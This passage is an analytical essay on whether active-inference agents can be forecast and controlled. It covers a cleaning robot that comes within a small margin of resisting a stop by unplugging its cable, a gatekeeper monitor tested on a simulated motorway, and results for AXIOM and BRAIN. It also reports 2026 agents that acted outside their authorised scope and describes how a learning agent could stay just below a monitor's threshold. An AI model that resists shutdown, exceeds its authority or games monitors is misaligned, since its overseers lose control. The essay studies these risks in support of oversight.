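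It also helps to record how close the robot came to resisting. The robot that left its cable alone when it expected few stops did so by a margin of only 0.008. An observer would have seen perfect cooperation, but a minor change in the model could reverse a difference that small.

An operator who counts successful stops needs many tests to show that a robot stops reliably. A robot that ignores one request in 99 still has about an 82 per cent chance of obeying 20 requests in a row. Even 300 stops without a failure would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. With an explicit model, the operator can instead calculate the rate from the scores and the precision, provided that the logged scores are the ones the robot acts on.

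### Finding out why a forecast failed

Suppose the robot vacuums 41 rooms in 100 instead of the forecast 62. The table shows three faults that would each produce this result.

| Condition of the robot | Vacuum | Lamp | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| As specified | 62 | 30 | 8 |
| Preference for "clean" has dropped to 0.84 | 41 | 46 | 13 |
| Model gives vacuuming a 40 per cent chance of cleaning a dirty floor | 41 | 46 | 13 |
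| Precision has dropped from 4 to 1 | 41 | 34 | 25 |

Counting all three actions would identify the drop in precision but would not distinguish the changed preference from the changed model. The operator would fix the first by restoring the preference, while the second might require a new brush. The operator can tell them apart in seconds by looking at the two tables, then confirm the cause by restoring the suspect value and checking that the forecast returns to 62.

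*Active Inference* cites work that calls active-inference agents intrinsically interpretable because they store explicit probabilities, precisions and causal relations. The claim seems right for a small robot, but an explicit belief can still be false. The robot's log could show a 0.95 probability that the floor is clean whether the floor is clean or a card is covering the sensor, so somebody also has to look at the floor. The operator should read the stored numbers directly, because Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, found that a language model's explanations of an agent's explicit beliefs could be fluent but wrong.

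### When a neural network supplies the model

Neural networks make some of these tests much harder than others. The operator can still swap the brush or press the stop button, since both happen outside the agent. The operator can also still forecast the agent's behaviour by running a copy in simulation, but can no longer check the forecast on paper. If the copy behaves strangely, the operator cannot find out why by running it again.

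An operator who does not know what the network's states represent cannot reliably change one preference. Inspecting beliefs is even harder, because a probability of 0.9 for state 17 out of 200 means little without a label. The operator can still read the policy scores, because each policy has one number, but has to recognise which sequence of motor commands would unplug the cable.

Some designs drop the explicit model of transitions. In *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) combine active inference with a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the whole distribution of future reward after each action. They report substantial performance gains on a range of control tasks, without having to learn how the world changes from step to step. An operator could see how much reward such an agent expected from an action, but not which events it expected along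 the way. If the cleaning robot were built this way, it would not have the table that identified the worn brush.

### A monitor with its own preferences

If the robot's preferences are wrong, its own scores can look excellent while it does the wrong thing, so they are a poor warning. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate monitor, called a gatekeeper, that holds the stakeholders' preferences and can intervene. The agent cannot see these preferences, which should make it harder for it to exploit mistakes in them.

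They tested the idea on a simulated motorway with 24 vehicles. Twelve made up the background traffic and changed lanes aggressively. The other twelve had two driving styles, "Hotshot", which tolerated tailgating and abrupt lane changes, and "Defensive". All the vehicles followed programmed driving rules, so none was an active-inference agent. A monitored vehicle started as a Hotshot, and every five steps its monitor did the following:

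1. It simulated 128 possible futures, each 10 steps long.
2. It calculated the expected loss from collisions, from driving too far from the target speed, and from closing in quickly on nearby vehicles. Later losses counted for less.
3. It replaced this score with the average for the monitored vehicles in the neighbourhood.
4. It switched the vehicle to Defensive if the score rose above 2.2, and back to Hotshot if it fell below 1.8.

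The gap between the two thresholds prevents constant switching, but a vehicle with a score of 2.0 may be driving in either style, depending on which threshold it crossed last. A forecast therefore needs the vehicle's history as well as its score.

Walters and colleagues ran 1,200 simulations of each configuration, with a maximum of 80 steps. Some runs ended early because of crashes.

| Vehicles monitored | Crashes | Other results |
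|---|---|---|
| None, all Hotshot | Most | Highest speed reward, but greater average loss than Defensive |
| 4 of 12, the rest always Hotshot | Slightly fewer | Between the extremes in the share of safer driving |
| All 12 | Close to the Defensive vehicles for the first half, then more | Lowest loss of all around step 25 |
| None, all Defensive | Fewest, but not zero | Lower speed reward |

When all twelve vehicles were monitored, typically 10 to 40 per cent were driving defensively at any time. For part of the run they were nearly as fast as the Hotshots and nearly as cautious as the Defensive drivers, a good result for a monitor that could only choose between two styles. With four vehicles monitored, crashes fell only slightly, although the abstract describes significant benefits even when few vehicles have monitors.

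The conditions were favourable because the monitors had access to the full state of the road and predicted futures using the simulation's true dynamics rather than a learned approximation. Walters and colleagues also assumed that the stated preferences were correct. Because nothing was hidden, they dropped the uncertainty terms and kept only the discounted expected loss. The experiment therefore supports monitoring against stated preferences, but it does not test expected free energy. Dropping those terms may have helped, since a monitor that matched distributions could rate a few crashes as acceptable for the same reason that the robot rated a few stains as acceptable.

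Sampling also limits what a monitor can foresee. If a manoeuvre has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a crash, none of the 128 sampled futures will include the crash in 88 per cent of checks. The penalty for closing in on other vehicles partly compensates, because it raises the score before any simulated crash occurs. Averaging can hide danger. If one vehicle scores 4 and the three others in its neighbourhood score 1, the average is 1.75 and none of them slows down, although a vehicle about to crash would often also raise a neighbour's score.

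Walters and colleagues say that stakeholders who want fewer collisions need only change their preferences or raise the collision penalty, but their experiment varied neither. It also did not show whether hiding the preferences works, because the simulated drivers could not learn. A learning agent might discover from experience which manoeuvres trigger the monitor and stay just below the threshold, without seeing the preferences behind it.

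### Larger agents and what they measured

*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that learns simple video games from the pixels on the screen. The agent divides each image into objects with a position, colour and shape, and learns a small set of rules for how they move and interact. It has no neural networks. The researchers compared its total reward with that of two reinforcement learners, BBF and DreamerV3, in ten games of 10,000 steps each. The table gives averages over ten runs for half of the games.

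| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |

AXIOM beat both competitors in six of the ten games, sometimes by a wide margin. Its averages for Drive and Cross were lower than theirs, although the paper's text claims that it did at least as well as both in every game. In eight games, AXIOM's average was higher without the information term, though many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers explain that this term can lead the agent to states that are informative but carry negative reward. An operator would see the agent making mistakes in order to learn from them.

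AXIOM's model is unusually easy to interpret for an agent that learns from images. The researchers could draw its predictions 32 steps ahead and map where on the screen it predicted gains or losses of points. An operator could turn such drawings into forecasts and count how many were correct, but the published comparison measures reward instead of forecast accuracy.

The researchers changed the environment halfway through a game. AXIOM coped well when the objects changed shape. When the objects changed colour, AXIOM treated them as new kinds of object and had to relearn how they moved, so its reward dipped before recovering. The researchers could prevent the dip by preparing the model for a colour change and having it identify objects by shape alone. This is a small example of people correcting an agent's beliefs through its explicit model. The researchers did not try editing AXIOM's preferences,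 which consisted of the game's reward.

*BRAIN* (Basaran, Maier and Dressler, 2026) reports tests of an agent of the same name on mobile-network hardware. The agent divided the radio capacity of one cell among three services, which needed high speed, short delays and reliable delivery. At each step it logged its beliefs about demand, the score of every available action and the action it took. An operator investigating a failed forecast needs almost exactly this record. When the researchers introduced a surge in traffic, all the learning agents met fewer of their service targets, but BRAIN's performance fell least and recovered fastest, without retraining. The researchers claim that BRAIN was up to 28.3 per cent more robust to such shifts than the agents they compared it with.

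Charts in the evaluation show BRAIN's belief that demand was low, medium or high for each service, and how the balance between learning and meeting targets changed. The charts are helpful, but the evaluation does not report what proportion of the beliefs were correct or test whether network staff could predict the agent's behaviour from them. Basaran and colleagues also announce tests of how BRAIN performs when its preferences are mis-specified, which would have been direct evidence about control, but the evaluation includes no results from these tests.

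A forecast needs the agent's running code because the published formulas may not match it. In BRAIN's listed procedure, the score is the risk minus the information gain. Risk already includes a bonus for varied observations, so this counts information twice and also rewards noise. With that score, vacuuming would get 0.00, the lamp −0.18 and waiting 0.14, and the cleaning robot would go round inspecting floors instead of cleaning them. Another equation in the same paper adds the information gain, which would make the agent avoid learning, although the accompanying text describes an agent that seeks information. These may be misprints that never reached the software. *EcoNet* (2025), which applies expected free energy to household energy use, similarly mislabels the sum of risk and ambiguity as "negative expected free energy". Anyone who took the label literally would rank the policies backwards.

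In robotics, the clearest evidence about control is still the experiment in which an obstacle blocked an arm and the motor commands kept growing, because it measured a dangerous response and led to a redesign. VERSES, the company behind AXIOM, reports peer-reviewed work on robots that operate without pre-training, and lists the robotics architecture among its August 2025 releases (VERSES, 2025). Even if a robot can do tasks without pre-training, an operator would still need to know how it responds to being stopped or to a change in its preferences.

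The same list says that AXIOM "beats Google's top AI". The published comparison was with Google's DreamerV3, which learns games and control tasks and is not a general-purpose assistant. In a VERSES press release carried by Stockwatch (2025), the company's chief executive says AXIOM will help make business agents "smarter, more reliable, efficient and explainable". The game results support the claim about efficiency, and the readable model gives some support to the claim about explainability. Showing that AXIOM is reliable in a business would require different tests, including some in which people interrupt the agent.

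None of these evaluations measured how often people correctly predicted an agent's behaviour from its specification, or whether an agent with a reason to resist correction would accept it. The colour change and the traffic surge tested how agents adapt to a new environment. The motorway monitor corrected vehicles while they were driving, but the vehicles had no way to resist.

### How this compares with the leading AI systems

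No leading general-purpose AI system of 2026 is publicly known to plan by expected free energy, but developers keep many details private, so some may. Akgül and colleagues, who want to make active inference more useful, write that it "has not delivered major practical gains in state-of-the-art RL". They think earlier attempts mostly rediscovered familiar methods of exploration.

The published agents are also small. AXIOM used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for DreamerV3, and played games with deliberately simple graphics. Its researchers designed its basic assumptions about objects by hand and left more complex games such as Minecraft to future work. A small model is easier for an operator to read, but it is not yet clear how much of that readability would remain in an agent that could write software or run a business.

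In 2026, several agents trained with reward acted outside their authorised scope. These incidents are a good reason to look for alternatives, but they do not show that active inference is safer. The agents involved had tools, network access and enough skill to find routes their developers had not intended. An active-inference agent that only moves a paddle or divides up radio capacity has had little opportunity to do the same, so the lack of similar incidents is weak evidence that it is safer.

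A fair comparison would give both kinds of agent the same task, tools, level of skill and opportunities to exceed their authority. Researchers would need to record failed attempts to exceed authority as well as successful ones, since the less capable agent might simply fail more often. The agents would also need equivalent goals, because carelessly writing the active-inference agent's preference distribution or the other agent's reward could bias the comparison against that agent.
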